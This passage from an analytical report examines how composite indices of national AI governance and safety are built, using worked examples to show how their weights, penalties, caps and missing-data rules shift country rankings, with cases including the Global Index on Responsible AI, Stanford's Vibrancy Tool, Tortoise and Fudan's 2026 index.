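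The index rewards public disclosure of government algorithms, one of its policy indicators, with up to 4 per cent of the total, but disclosure can lower a country's final score if it reveals misuse. A country with 59 points, none of them for disclosure, would raise its raw total to 63 by earning full marks on that indicator. If disclosure then revealed one case of misuse, its final score would be 60.5, still a gain. With two cases it would be 58.6, lower than if the government had disclosed nothing.

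### Caps and minimum requirements

A cap would prevent compensation more reliably, because it sets a maximum total for any country with a documented case, whatever its other scores. The table compares the published penalty with a cap of 50 for the example country.

| Rule | No cases | One case | Four cases | Four cases, with AI policy raised to 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published penalty | 59.0 | 56.6 | 53.1 | 63.9 |
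| Cap of 50 | 59.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

Under the cap, better policies can't raise a country's score above the limit until the misuse stops, but countries that would score below the limit anyway are unaffected. If a cap of 50 replaced the penalty, 15 of the 35 countries would drop to 50, including the Netherlands, Germany and Uruguay. The other 20, including China, Israel, Belarus and Myanmar, would lose no points. The index could apply both rules, but the cap would still lower scores most in countries where misuse is easiest to discover. The Netherlands would lose 27 points from its raw total, partly because its government is unusually open.

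A minimum requirement is a condition a country must meet to receive a total or a high rank, such as a score of at least 20 on every pillar. It would stop strong policies from offsetting a low civil society score. A threshold of 20 would exclude Latvia and Estonia, which are both in the top ten but score about 12.5 on civil society. That would be hard to justify, since the team has doubts about the civil society data.

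A geometric mean would also limit compensation between pillars. Adeleke and colleagues tried one in their robustness tests, and it changed the ranking more than any other choice they tested. But they calculated their published rank ranges, such as 21st to 33rd for the United States and 40th to 72nd for China, only from versions with arithmetic averages, so the ranges do not show how much the ranking depends on allowing compensation. A geometric mean of the pillars would not solve the problem of misuse, because documented cases are not part of any pillar.

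A minimum requirement for openness looks more promising. The index already has indicators for access to public information and for civil society's ability to hold governments to account. A country that scored below a set level on these could be marked "not assessable" for misuse instead of receiving a clean record. Governments would then gain less from secrecy, and readers could distinguish a country without known misuse from one where nobody can investigate it.

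The penalty should probably stay small until detection is more even across countries, because a penalty large enough to prevent offsetting would fall mainly on open countries. A cap might still be reasonable for the worst cases, if the team first defined them by how many people were affected and how serious the harm was.

### Comparison with the 2024 edition

As Adeleke and colleagues note, the total scores of the two editions are not comparable. The first edition had three dimensions and 19 thematic areas, included universities and companies among the non-state actors, and used general national conditions to adjust scores. The second has five dimensions, counts only civil society organisations as non-state actors, and makes enabling conditions a separate pillar.

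The Netherlands and Germany led the first edition, which covered 138 countries, according to Aix-Marseille University. In the second, the Netherlands is fifth, but it would still be first without the penalties. A reader who compared only the ranks could wrongly conclude that Dutch policy had deteriorated or that other countries had overtaken it.

To compare some individual measures between 2024 and 2026, the team matched 14 of the 2026 indicators to their nearest 2024 equivalents and reclassified the older evidence where definitions had changed. It compares only simple facts, such as whether a country has a framework, whether the framework is binding, and whether there is at least one initiative.

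Published percentages from the two editions are less reliable. ICTworks reported that 34 countries, or 25 per cent, had government frameworks on technical safety in the first edition. In the second, 51 per cent had frameworks on safety and security. The Global Center on AI Governance (2024) found that 39 per cent of countries had national AI strategies, while in 2026, 54 per cent had a national AI policy or equivalent framework. Both increases probably reflect real growth, but the categories and the countries have changed.

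The matched evidence also points to growth in safety policy. About 30 countries that had no safety and security framework in the first edition have one in the second. Ten of them are in Europe, and nine of those ten are covered through the EU's AI Act. The Act also accounts for 51 of the 76 new cases of binding coverage across all the matched indicators, and it can't produce the same gain again in the next edition.

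## How weights are chosen, and how much rankings depend on them

The Global Index on Responsible AI uses weights of 60, 10 and 30 per cent, chosen largely by judgement, and most index builders choose weights in a similar way. Two other AI rankings better show how much such judgements matter. Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool lets users change its default weights, and Campello and colleagues recalculated the Global AI Index, published by the British news company Tortoise Media, without fixed weights.

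Neither the Stanford tool nor the Tortoise index is an index of AI safety. The Stanford tool has pillars for responsible AI, policy and public opinion, but nothing on international cooperation. The Tortoise index measures AI capacity and covers governance only through two small dimensions, government strategy and the operating environment.

### How Stanford set its default weights

Four senior members of Stanford's AI Index team each weighted every pillar and indicator on a scale from 0 to 10, and the tool uses the median for each. Index builders call this expert allocation or budget allocation. In the usual version, each expert divides 100 points, as the core team of the Global Index on Responsible AI did for its first edition.

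Fattorini and colleagues give a reason for most of the pillar weights.

| Pillar | Weight | Share of the total | Main reason for a weight below 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 10 | 28.6% | – |
| Economy | 8 | 22.9% | No data on how widely businesses use AI |
| Infrastructure | 6 | 17.1% | No data on data centres |
| Policy and governance | 4 | 11.4% | No data on government AI budgets |
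| Responsible AI | 2 | 5.7% | Thin data; overlap with research |
| Education | 2 | 5.7% | Data favour English-speaking countries |
| Public opinion | 2 | 5.7% | Less relevant than policy |
| Diversity | 1 | 2.9% | One indicator with low coverage |

Of the pillars with low weights, only public opinion is weighted low mainly because the team thought it mattered less. The team considered education and responsible AI relatively important, but each has a weight of less than 6 per cent. A reader who sees only the weights would probably conclude that Stanford's experts don't care much about responsible AI. It would be clearer to publish two numbers for each pillar, one for importance and one for data quality, and multiply them to get the weight.

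Expert allocation assumes that the experts know what matters and can express it in points. Four colleagues from one team are likely to share some blind spots. A median can also hide disagreement, since answers of 2, 2, 8 and 8 give a weight of 5, which nobody chose. The OECD handbook advises against asking experts to divide points among more than about a dozen indicators, because people lose track of the comparisons.

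### How far ranks move under different settings

Users can change all of these weights with sliders. *The AI Index 2021 Report* (Zhang, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier version of the tool that also let them compare countries by their own preferences. Stanford also publishes a population-adjusted ranking and three sub-indices, which amount to setting the weights of the other pillars to zero. These are the leaders for 2023.

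| Setting | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default weights | United States | China | United Kingdom |
| Research and infrastructure only | United States | China | India |
| Economy only | United States | China | Luxembourg |
| Policy and public opinion only | United States | United Kingdom | Belgium |
| Default weights, per head | Luxembourg | Singapore | United States |

With the default weights, the United States has 70.1 points and China 40.2, so most reasonable changes to the weights leave the United States ahead. A user could still put China first, with a score of 100, by counting only the number of AI papers in journals and at conferences, where China leads the world.

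Smaller countries move much further. Luxembourg and Belgium are outside the top ten in the default ranking, but Luxembourg is third on the economy and Belgium is third on policy and public opinion. Singapore rises from tenth to second in the per-head version. That version changes the data but not the weights, so the choice of data may matter more than the choice of weights.

In the middle of the ranking, tiny changes are enough. The United Arab Emirates is fifth with 22.72 points and France sixth with 22.54. Moving one percentage point of weight from the economy to policy would put France ahead if its relative advantage were at least 18 points:

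0.01 × (France's lead on policy + the Emirates' lead on the economy) ≥ 0.18

That seems quite likely, because the Emirates' strength is its economy pillar and policy is one of France's strengths. Fattorini and colleagues advise readers to treat ranks below the top few flexibly.

The gaps have since narrowed further. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) extended the data to 2024 and used fewer indicators. According to AIgazine's *US Tops 2025 AI Rankings*, South Korea is now fourth with 17.24 points and Canada tenth with 15.56, so the seven countries from fourth to tenth place are within 1.7 points of one another.

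In Stanford HAI's *Global AI Power Rankings*, Vanessa Parli, HAI's director of research, says the tool is the only national AI index that lets users adjust the weights. The sliders help anyone with a specific question, but the tool still needs good defaults because the default ranking is the one that gets reported. Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub*, for example, gives the default scores.

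### A weight is a rate of exchange

The first section's weights of 0.4 for technical safety and 0.1 for trust make one point of technical safety worth four points of trust. To see why, suppose that a country's technical safety changes by a points and its trust by b points, while its other scores stay the same. Its total then changes by:

0.4 × a + 0.1 × b

The total stays the same when this is zero, so b = −4 × a. In an arithmetic mean, this rate of exchange does not depend on the country's current scores.

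The trade looks stranger in the original units. Suppose technical safety is measured only by the number of AI safety papers, scaled from 0 to China's 9,521, and trust ranges from Finland's 25 per cent to Nigeria's 79 per cent. One point of technical safety is then about 95 papers, and four points of trust are about 2.2 per cent of the adult population. Hardly anyone would openly propose that exchange. The rate would also change if Nigeria dropped out of the survey, because a narrower range makes each percentage point of trust worth more.

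The Stanford tool has some odd rates of its own. A national AI strategy is a yes-or-no indicator with 10 of the 26 points in the policy pillar, and private investment has 10 of the 63 points in the economy pillar. Their shares of the total are:

national AI strategy: 10/26 × 4/35 = 4.4%

private investment in AI: 10/63 × 8/35 = 3.6%

A country that adopts its first strategy gains 4.4 points. The United States gets 3.6 points for its $67.2 billion of private AI investment in 2023, the most of any country. The four experts probably didn't mean to value a policy document above that investment. They set weights within each pillar and then between pillars, and comparing the strategy with the investment requires multiplying the two.

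### Why nominal and effective weights differ

Unlike the rate of exchange, which applies to changes within one country, a dimension's effective weight depends on differences between countries. Paruolo and colleagues measure it as the share of the variation in the total that would disappear, on average, if the dimension were held fixed. If the dimension and the total have a linear relationship, this share is their squared correlation.

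The correlation depends on how the dimension varies with the total (their covariance). For technical safety, with the standard deviation written as σ, this is:

cov(x₁, total) = w₁σ₁² + w₂cov(x₁, x₂) + w₃cov(x₁, x₃) + w₄cov(x₁, x₄)

The first term comes from the dimension's own weight and spread. The others come from its relationships with the other dimensions. The effective weight is then:

effective weight = cov(x₁, total)² / (σ₁² × σ²total)

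If the four dimensions are unrelated, this simplifies to:

effective weight = w₁²σ₁² / (w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂² + w₃²σ₃² + w₄²σ₄²)

A dimension's effective weight depends on the square of its assigned weight and the square of its spread across countries. If countries differ equally on every dimension, a dimension with an assigned weight of 0.4 therefore has 16 times the effective weight of one with 0.1, even though a one-point gain on the first offsets only a four-point loss on the second.

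The next table applies the formulas to an invented index with equal weights. In the last column, technical safety and trust have a correlation of −0.5, similar to the real pattern in which trust tends to be lower in richer countries.

| Dimension | Nominal weight | Standard deviation | Effective weight, all unrelated | Effective weight, safety and trust opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety | 25% | 20 | 53% | 41% |
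| Governance | 25% | 15 | 30% | 41% |
| Public trust | 25% | 10 | 13% | 0% |
| International cooperation | 25% | 5 | 3% | 5% |

Trust has no effective weight in the last column, because each extra point of trust comes, on average, with one point less of technical safety, and the two cancel out. The AGILE Index has real examples, since two of its four pillars contribute nothing to the gap between rich and poorer countries. (The last column doesn't add up to 100 per cent because two of the dimensions are correlated.)

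A builder could try to correct this by changing the nominal weights. If the dimensions are uncorrelated, equal effective weights require nominal weights of 12 per cent for technical safety, 16 for governance, 24 for trust and 48 for cooperation. But one point of cooperation would then be worth four points of technical safety, which few people would defend. A single set of weights rarely produces both sensible trade-offs between dimensions and the intended influence for each. Standardising each dimension to the same spread solves part of the problem, but correlations between dimensions still affect their influence.

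Builders should probably choose weights as rates of exchange between dimensions, because that is how the formula uses them. They should probably also publish the effective weights next to the chosen ones, so that readers can see if a dimension has no influence on the ranking.

### Equal weights

*The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes* (Puerta Pereira, 2025) describes nine AI indices. Three use equal weights: the Government AI Readiness Index from the consultancy Oxford Insights, the International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index, and the AI and Democratic Values Index from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American non-profit. Using equal weights means assuming that one point on any dimension is worth the same as one point on any other.

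As in the AGILE Index, they rarely stay equal below the top level. In the 2024 Government AI Readiness Index, all pillars, dimensions and indicators count equally within their group. One dimension has a single indicator, whether the country has a national AI strategy, and another has five, including cybersecurity:

national AI strategy: 1/3 × 1/4 = 8.3%

cybersecurity: 1/3 × 1/4 × 1/5 = 1.7%

The strategy therefore counts five times as much as cybersecurity.

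The handling of missing values can also make equal weights unequal in practice. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) takes the plain average of six clusters of scores. One cluster averages up to five scores, leaving out any zeros. A country with scores of 8, 8, 8, 8 and 0 out of 10 would get 8 for the cluster, while one with a 2 instead of the 0 would get 6.8. Leaving out a zero is sensible when it means that no data exist. But one of the five scores uses min-max scaling, which could give the weakest country a genuine zero, and leaving that out would raise the country's average.

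### Pairwise comparison, statistics, self-chosen weights and opinion polls

Experts may find it easier to compare two dimensions at a time than to divide 100 points among all of them. In pairwise comparison, an expert might judge technical safety twice as important as governance, and governance twice as important as trust. If the expert then rates technical safety four times as important as trust, the answers are consistent and the weights are 57, 29 and 14 per cent. If the expert instead rates it eight times as important, the answers are inconsistent, and the usual calculation gives a compromise of about 64, 26 and 10 per cent.

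Pairwise comparison makes contradictions in experts' judgments visible, but the number of questions grows quickly. Four dimensions need six comparisons, and the Stanford tool's 42 indicators would need 861. Experts' answers can also be consistent but wrong. And judging how much more important one dimension is than another is different from judging how much trust, for example, one would give up for a gain elsewhere.

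Principal component analysis sets weights without experts, using the weighted combination of indicators that captures the most variation between countries. The method assumes that the index should measure whatever the indicators have in common, which can be badly wrong for AI safety. For example, if technical safety and governance have a correlation of 0.8 with each other and −0.5 with trust, the first component gives trust a negative weight, so higher trust would lower a country's score. An important safeguard that varies independently of the other indicators would get a weight near zero. Fattorini and colleagues mention the method but note that its results can be hard to interpret.

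They also mention regression, in which the builder chooses the weights that best predict some outcome. This would be attractive if there were a good measure of the harm that countries prevent. Without one, the builder would have to use a proxy, such as reported incidents, and any faults in the proxy would carry over into the weights.

The "benefit of the doubt" method gives each country the weights that suit it best, then compares its total with the highest that any country gets under those weights. The rationale is that a government's strengths may reflect its priorities. A country that still does badly has little reason to object to the weights, which is useful if countries are likely to dispute the result. But the method often fails to separate countries. In the first section's example, Country A scores 80, 70, 30 and 60 and Country B scores 55, 60, 75 and 60. A would put all its weight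 on technical safety and B on trust, and both would get 100 per cent. Both would still get 100 per cent if every weight had to be between 10 and 40 per cent. The method also lets a country with untested models give testing the least weight, which is strange in an index of safety.

The last option is to poll the public, which gives the weights some democratic legitimacy that four experts cannot provide. But people asked about priorities mostly report what worries them at the time, and their answers could change after one well-publicised accident. A global index also needs a rule for whose public counts, and averaging by population would give India and China a large influence on every other country's score. Most people also know little about how their country governs AI, as the Melbourne survey found.

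Polls might work better if they asked people to choose between invented countries. If most people preferred a country with a ten-point lead on technical safety to one with a thirty-point lead on trust, their choice would directly show that they give technical safety more than three times the weight of trust. The same questions would improve expert panels.

### The Tortoise index with random weights

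Tortoise's 2023 index scores 62 countries by a weighted sum of seven dimensions. The weights are 0.26 for research, 0.24 for commercial ventures, 0.15 for talent, 0.14 for development, 0.11 for infrastructure, 0.06 for the operating environment and 0.04 for government strategy. They depend partly on how complete the data are.

When Campello and colleagues moved 0.01 of weight from the operating environment to infrastructure, Canada and South Korea, in fifth and sixth place, swapped positions.

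They then replaced the fixed weights with random ones, drawing a number between 0 and 1 for each dimension, ranking the countries, and repeating this many times. The share of draws in which a country comes fourth, for example, estimates its probability of being fourth. To get a single ranking, they compared countries in pairs and placed one above the other if it ranked higher in more than half of the draws. In a second version, the random weights had to keep Tortoise's order, with research always highest and government strategy lowest.

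| Country | Tortoise's weights | Random weights | Random weights in Tortoise's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| China | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Canada | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| South Korea | 6 | 4 | 9 |
| Israel | 7 | below 10 | 5 |
| Germany | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Switzerland | 9 | below 10 | 6 |
| Finland | 10 | 8 | below 10 |

The United States and China kept their places in every variant, and Singapore fell to fourth in only one. Changing the weights can reverse the order of two countries only if each is ahead of the other on at least one measure, so a country that leads on nearly everything is unlikely to move. South Korea can rank fourth or ninth, depending on whether the index's builder gives more weight to research than to government strategy.

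Random weights give each dimension one seventh of the total on average, which is not a neutral choice. The combined weight of research and commercial ventures falls from 50 per cent to about 29, and the weight of government strategy rises from 4 to 14. The first simulation is therefore close to an equal-weights index, which probably explains the fall in the United Kingdom's rank more than any instability does. If Tortoise had split research into two dimensions, research would have received about twice as much weight on average.

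Campello and colleagues found that their rankings are closer than Tortoise's to the rankings in the individual draws, and describe them as more robust. Their rankings are closer partly because they summarise those same draws. Results also varied less when the weights had to follow an order. This finding is more useful, because people who can't agree on exact weights may still agree that one dimension matters more than another, and that can settle many of the comparisons.

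### Allowing for overlap

The study also addresses double counting. Research correlates at 0.86 with commercial ventures and 0.85 with development, so countries that score well on one usually score well on the others. Campello and colleagues use a formula called the Choquet integral, which gives less credit for a second high score on an overlapping dimension.

Take an index with two overlapping indicators, AI safety papers and AI safety patents, each with a weight of 0.5. With a fairly strong correction for overlap, the formula might be:

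total = 0.3 × papers + 0.3 × patents + 0.4 × the higher of the two

A country that scores 80 on papers and 40 on patents gets 68, while a plain average would give it 60. Raising its patent score to 80 would add 12 points, compared with 20 under the plain average.

With Tortoise's own weights, the team's preferred version of the method changed the top of the ranking little. Canada and South Korea swapped places, as did Israel and Germany. But across all 62 countries, about 21 per cent of pairs of countries changed order, so the ranking is much less settled lower down.

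The preferred version is also very mild. It corrects every pair in proportion to its correlation, but the correction cannot make a dimension's own weight negative. Government strategy has a weight of only 0.04, which limits the correction for every pair to about one thirtieth of the correlation. Research and commercial ventures have a correlation of 0.86, so their correction is just 0.03. A second version corrects that pair by 0.19 and moves South Korea above the United Kingdom, but makes no correction for some other pairs that clearly overlap. The small effect of the preferred version is therefore weak evidence that overlap doesn't matter.

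It is also unclear whether overlap should always be penalised. Principal component analysis would tend to give research a high weight because of these correlations, while the Choquet integral reduces its influence for the same reason. Correlations alone can't show which treatment is right. Two indicators may rise together because they measure the same thing, as papers and citations partly do, or because the same countries do two separate useful things. If countries with strong incident reporting also tend to test their models, both activities still deserve full credit.

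### The OECD.AI Index

The OECD published an AI index of its 38 member countries in February 2026. The index has five components, one for each recommendation to governments in the OECD AI Principles: investing in research, fostering an inclusive ecosystem for AI, shaping governance and policy, preparing workers, and cooperating internationally. Of the four dimensions of AI safety, the index covers governance and international cooperation best.

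The list of components therefore comes from a document that governments had already agreed on, which is a better starting point than most indices have, but the list doesn't determine the weights. The OECD (2026) covers weighting, missing data and aggregation in a technical paper on the index's 28 indicators. Its public overview explains the components but doesn't give their weights. If the five components counted equally, international cooperation would make up 20 per cent of the total, the same as investment in research, although nothing in the list of five recommendations implies that they matter equally.

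The OECD states that the index is "not intended as a country ranking" and should help governments find their strengths and weaknesses. The component scores are enough for that purpose. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) compares each country's score on a component with the median of the 38 countries. This comparison does not require weighting the components, and a government learns more from it than from a total score.

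### What a sensitivity test should publish

Many indices report only that the results were similar under other weights. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), which scores laws against misinformation, is typical. Its main index gives 1 point for covering the subject, 1 for powers to order corrections, 2 for removal of content, 3 for fines and 5 for imprisonment. An alternative index gives 1 point for each. The regional findings were consistent under both, but individual countries could still change places. For example, a law with coverage and imprisonment scores 6 in the main index and 2 in the alternative, while a law with coverage, correction and removal scores 4 and 3.

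A proper test tries many combinations of weights and reports a range of ranks for each country, such as the range containing 90 per cent of its results. If a country's range runs from fourth to ninth, a rise from seventh to sixth is not meaningful. The test should also report the probability that one country is ahead of another, especially for countries with adjacent ranks.

With completely random weights, the probability that Country A ranks ahead of Country B is 39 per cent. If people agree only that technical safety should count most, followed by governance, cooperation and trust in that order, it rises to almost 99 per cent. Publishing both figures would show the two governments that their dispute is really about the order of the dimensions, because once that is settled the exact weights hardly affect which country is ahead.

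The range of weights tested also needs a justification, because tiny changes will make any index look stable, while giving one dimension nearly all the weight will make most indices look useless. A sensible range is the one across which experts disagree. Stanford could publish the ranking under each of its four experts' own weights, next to the ranking based on their median. The test should also vary choices other than weights, such as whether to use totals or per-head figures.

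### Whether equal weights are at least transparent

Defenders of equal weights can accept all of this and reply that every other method is also arbitrary and harder to follow. Anyone can check a plain average, and its builder can't adjust the weights after seeing the results to help a favoured country. This safeguard matters because governments fund many of the indices that rank them.

The reply is partly right, but a builder who can't adjust the weights can still adjust the dimensions. With four equal dimensions, B leads A by 62.5 to 60. Suppose that the builder splits governance into laws and institutions, and that both countries score the same on each half as they did on the whole:

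A: (80 + 70 + 70 + 30 + 60) / 5 = 62

B: (55 + 60 + 60 + 75 + 60) / 5 = 62

The countries are now tied. If the builder splits technical safety instead, A leads by 64 to 61. Every version uses equal weights, so a reader who sees only one has no reason to suspect that the grouping determined the result.

Equal weights are a reasonable default when nobody has a good argument for different ones, if the builder fixes the dimensions before looking at the scores and publishes the effective weights. An index with unequal weights can be just as open if its data, weights and code are public, as they are for the Global Index on Responsible AI.

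## How the choice of dimensions and sources shapes a score: two indices of 2026

Scores in an equally weighted index still depend on what its builders choose to include. Two composite indices from the summer of 2026 weight their main parts equally. One comes from a research centre in Shanghai and includes dimensions on which China does well. The other scores nineteen "AI middle powers", takes about a third of its total from other composite indices, and sometimes leaves out zeros.

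### The Global AI Governance Index

The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Global AI Governance Index (2026)* scores 40 economies on 37 indicators. The centre, at Fudan University, released it on 17 July 2026 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Each of the four dimensions makes up a quarter of the total:

- capability, meaning computing power, algorithms and data
- responsibility, meaning participation in international rules and research, and trustworthy governance at home
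- inclusiveness, meaning whether AI reaches disadvantaged groups, speakers of many languages and poorer countries
- sustainability, which combines clean energy, investment, skills and public attitudes.

The index covers governance and international cooperation best of the four dimensions of AI safety. It measures public trust with a single indicator, which makes up 2.8 per cent of the total, and technical safety mainly with a count of AI incidents, which makes up 4.2 per cent.

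The United States leads overall with 77.5 points, followed by China (71.4), France (57.6), Canada (53.3) and the United Kingdom (52.1). The mean is 39.3. China leads on inclusiveness with 75.1 points. France leads on responsibility, the dimension closest to AI safety, with 79.7, just ahead of China and the United States.

| Dimension | United States | China | Effect on the American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
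| Capability and sustainability (average) | 86.2 | 66.3 | +10.0 |
| Responsibility | 77.2 | 78.0 | −0.2 |
| Inclusiveness | 60.4 | 75.1 | −3.7 |
| Total | 77.5 | 71.4 | 6.1 |

Without inclusiveness, the United States would lead by 13.0 points. Including it cuts that lead by more than half but leaves the United States first. Inclusiveness would need about 47 per cent of the total weight to put China ahead, if the other three dimensions shared the rest equally.

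The centre presents inclusiveness and sustainability together as its original contribution. Sustainability favours the United States, which scores about 76.5. China's capability score is slightly below its 78.0 for responsibility, which implies a sustainability score of roughly 55 to 60. This gap roughly offsets China's advantage on inclusiveness.

### What open-weight models and digital aid contribute

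An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its trained parameters, so that anyone can download and run it. The index counts each country's open-weight models and also measures how much each country spends on digital infrastructure in the Global South, the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America. Their shares of the total are small:

open-weight models: 1/4 × 1/3 × 1/4 = 2.1%

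digital infrastructure finance: 1/4 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 2.8%

China ranks first on both, so it gets 100 points for each. Even if the United States scored zero on both, the two together would give China an advantage of only 4.9 points, which is less than the American lead.

The real advantage is smaller, because the index takes logarithms of both figures before rescaling them. Suppose the leader has 100 open-weight models, another country has 10 and the lowest has one. Min-max scaling would give the middle country 9 points if applied to the raw counts, but gives it 50 when applied to their logarithms.

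Open-weight models matter more further down the ranking. Canada scores highest on the group of four indicators that covers these models, their licences, their languages and the cost of running them. The group makes up 8.3 per cent of the total, so a 14.4-point lead over the United Kingdom on it would account for Canada's entire 1.2-point lead overall. Most of the 40 economies score between 30 and 45, where a point or two can move an economy several places.

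Help for poorer countries also counts outside inclusiveness. Capability includes the number of countries in the Global South that a country's cloud companies serve. Responsibility includes leadership of international initiatives for the South and research papers with Southern co-authors. Together with the three aid indicators, these make up one sixth of the total. China leads the United States by 0.8 points on responsibility. A 6.4-point advantage on leadership of Southern initiatives, where China ranks first, would be enough to produce that lead.

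### The authors' reasons

The Fudan team argue that existing indices focus on technical and economic capability because rich countries are strong in it. Most people live in countries that will not build advanced models, and being able to afford and use AI is a more pressing concern for them. Stanford's AI Vibrancy Tool, for example, measures diversity within a country but not what that country does for other countries. The team count open-weight models because they lower the cost of access, and cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example.

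Other governments share this concern. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the consultations before the United Nations' first Global Dialogue on AI Governance drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. An index for governments therefore has a good reason to include capacity-building, but the consultations suggest that it is a different subject from safety.

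Open-weight models help a university in Nairobi that can't pay for a commercial service, but a developer can't recall a model once it is published, and users can remove its safeguards. An index of access should probably give countries a higher score for publishing more of these models, while scoring them on safety would first require assessing what the models can do.

### Whether the dimensions suit China

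The obvious objection is that a Chinese centre chose to measure what China is good at. The Fudan team write that their framework closely matches China's ideas about global AI governance, and they call the results evidence for a "Chinese approach". In *AI for good, co-creating the future*, Chen (2026), the centre's executive director and the index's chief expert, treats capacity-building and inclusiveness as central to Chinese policy.

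President Xi Jinping opened the conference on the day of the index's release. He called for open source and for help to the Global South, as 虞 (2026) reported in *创新指数美国第一中国第二 人工智能正成为造福全人类的国际公共产品*. The president of Fudan University says the central and Shanghai governments back the centre, according to the China Daily article *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026).

Researchers who share their government's view of what matters would choose much the same indicators in good faith, so none of this shows that anyone picked them to raise China's score. *The Rankings Game* (Beaumont and Towns 2021), a review of research on country rankings, treats the choice of what to count as unavoidably political. That choice is also political when an American university gives most of the weight to research and the economy.

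Economists have measured a national bias of this sort in credit ratings. In *The Home Bias in Sovereign Ratings*, Fuchs and Gehring compared the ratings that nine agencies in six countries gave to up to 143 governments between 1990 and 2013. On a 21-point scale, the average agency rated its home country almost one category higher than its treatment of other countries would justify. The main reason was cultural closeness, which seems to make analysts more optimistic about risks. In June 2013, seven of eight home countries got a better rating from their own agencies than from foreign ones.

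The same test would not detect any home advantage in the Fudan index. Fuchs and Gehring tested whether an agency treats its own country differently from others with similar economies and politics. An index applies one formula to every country, so any home advantage comes from the choice of indicators. A better check would be to have researchers in several countries choose indicators independently and then compare the resulting rankings.

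Size may help China more than inclusiveness does. China ranks first on 12 of the 37 indicators, and nine of those are totals or counts, such as AI papers, connected devices and gigawatts of renewable energy. For data volume and connected devices, the team worked out national figures from regional ones. Many indicators grow with the size of the country, and the two largest economies finish far ahead of all the others, which makes it hard to accept the team's conclusion that the quality of AI governance is independent of economic size.

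Two of the three aid indicators, the share of aid that comes without conditions and the share of promised money that donors pay out, rely on OECD data alone. China does not belong to the OECD's committee of donor countries, so its values on these two are probably estimates. The team fill gaps with the average of the countries that look most similar on other indicators, and hardly any country looks similar to China.

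The word "conditions" is also ambiguous. The OECD calls aid untied when the recipient may buy from suppliers in any country. The Fudan team praise Chinese finance for having no political conditions, but a loan without political demands can still require the borrower to hire the lender's companies.

On the whole, the index is a reasonable account of what China and many poorer countries want from AI governance. China's second place depends little on the disputed indicators, since almost 14 points separate it from France. Its first place on inclusiveness, which is the result the centre advertises, depends on them much more.

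### A score for middle powers

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* studies AI rules in places that have no leading AI developer. Its composite score is meant only to show that the sample covers a wide range, and it does. All the jurisdictions except the European Union have a score out of 10, from 3.42 for Kenya to 8.15 for France, and adjacent scores differ by at most 0.55. The composite would be much weaker as a ranking, and its published method is detailed enough to show why.

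The six equally weighted clusters are economic influence, defence, resources and computing, diplomatic agility, democracy and AI governance, and participation in international AI governance. The last two correspond to governance and international cooperation. No cluster covers technical safety or public trust.

Military strength therefore counts as much as democracy and AI governance combined. India has the highest defence score, at 9.68, but only 4.64 for democracy and AI governance. If the score used only those two clusters, India would fall from 7th place to 11th and Chile would rise from 14th to 10th.

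### Counting the same fact several times

About nine of the composite's 25 components are themselves composite indices, and they supply roughly a third of the total. This practice is common, though usually on a smaller scale. WIPO's *Global Innovation Index 2025* (2025), for example, includes ten composites among its 78 indicators.

The risk is that one underlying fact enters by several routes. Take the quality of a country's public institutions. The cluster on democracy and AI governance has seven ingredients:

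- whether the country has an AI regulator or safety institute
- whether it has a general AI law
- Transparency International's Corruption Perceptions Index
- Oxford Insights' ranking of governments' readiness for AI
- the International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index
- the Center for AI and Digital Policy's index of AI and democratic values
- the CORDA Democratic AI-Readiness Index.

The Corruption Perceptions Index deals almost entirely with public institutions. But honest and competent officials should also make a government readier for AI, a country better prepared for it, and democratic safeguards more reliable. They probably even make it easier to pass a law and set up a regulator.

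Each ingredient has a nominal weight of 1/7 × 1/6, or 2.4 per cent. Suppose that the quality of institutions determines the whole of the corruption score and a quarter of each of the other four indices. Its real share is then:

(1 + 4 × 0.25) / 7 × 1/6 = 4.8%

That is twice the weight a reader of the list would expect. A larger weight for good institutions may be justified, but nobody chose this one. A mistake about a country's institutions could also affect several components at once, for example if several indices relied on the same expert survey.

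The study guards against the more visible kinds of double counting. An EU member with its own AI law gets credit only for the stronger of the national and European laws. The composite uses only the research, talent and infrastructure pillars of Stanford's AI Vibrancy Tool, which leaves out the policy pillar. Overlap inside other organisations' indices is harder to remove, because a builder would have to separate each index into its original indicators and use those instead.

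Rankings that borrow from the same index are also less independent than they look. The Fudan index takes 4.2 per cent of its total from the governance pillar of the same Oxford Insights ranking. If both composites rate a government highly, part of that agreement comes from their shared use of Oxford Insights.

### When a zero disappears

A zero can mean that a country has none of something, or that nobody has measured it. The middle-power composite's "adaptive mean", the rule that leaves zeros out of the cluster on economic influence, is meant for missing data, but it also makes some improvements costly. With three scores, one of them zero:

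zero left out: (8 + 6) / 2 = 7

after a small improvement: (8 + 6 + 0.5) / 3 = 4.8

If the zero had counted from the start, the average would have risen from 4.7 to 4.8.

The study's own rules can produce this result. One of the cluster's five scores is based on a country's place in a list of the top 15 for AI investment. The cluster average includes the 0.5 given to a country that the list's compilers assessed but placed outside the top 15, and leaves out the zero given to a country they did not assess. If a country's other four scores average 5, being assessed and missing the top 15 lowers its cluster score from 5 to 4.1 and its total by 0.15. Five pairs of countries in adjacent rows of the table have totals that differ by less than that. Even ninth place would lower the country's score, because it is worth only 4.7.

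In that example, the country has merely become visible. A clearer fault is that the rule also drops the real zero that min-max scaling gives the country where AI use is least widespread. At least one jurisdiction has almost certainly benefited, and its score would probably fall if more of its people started using AI. Readers can't identify it because the study publishes cluster scores but not the scores that make them up.

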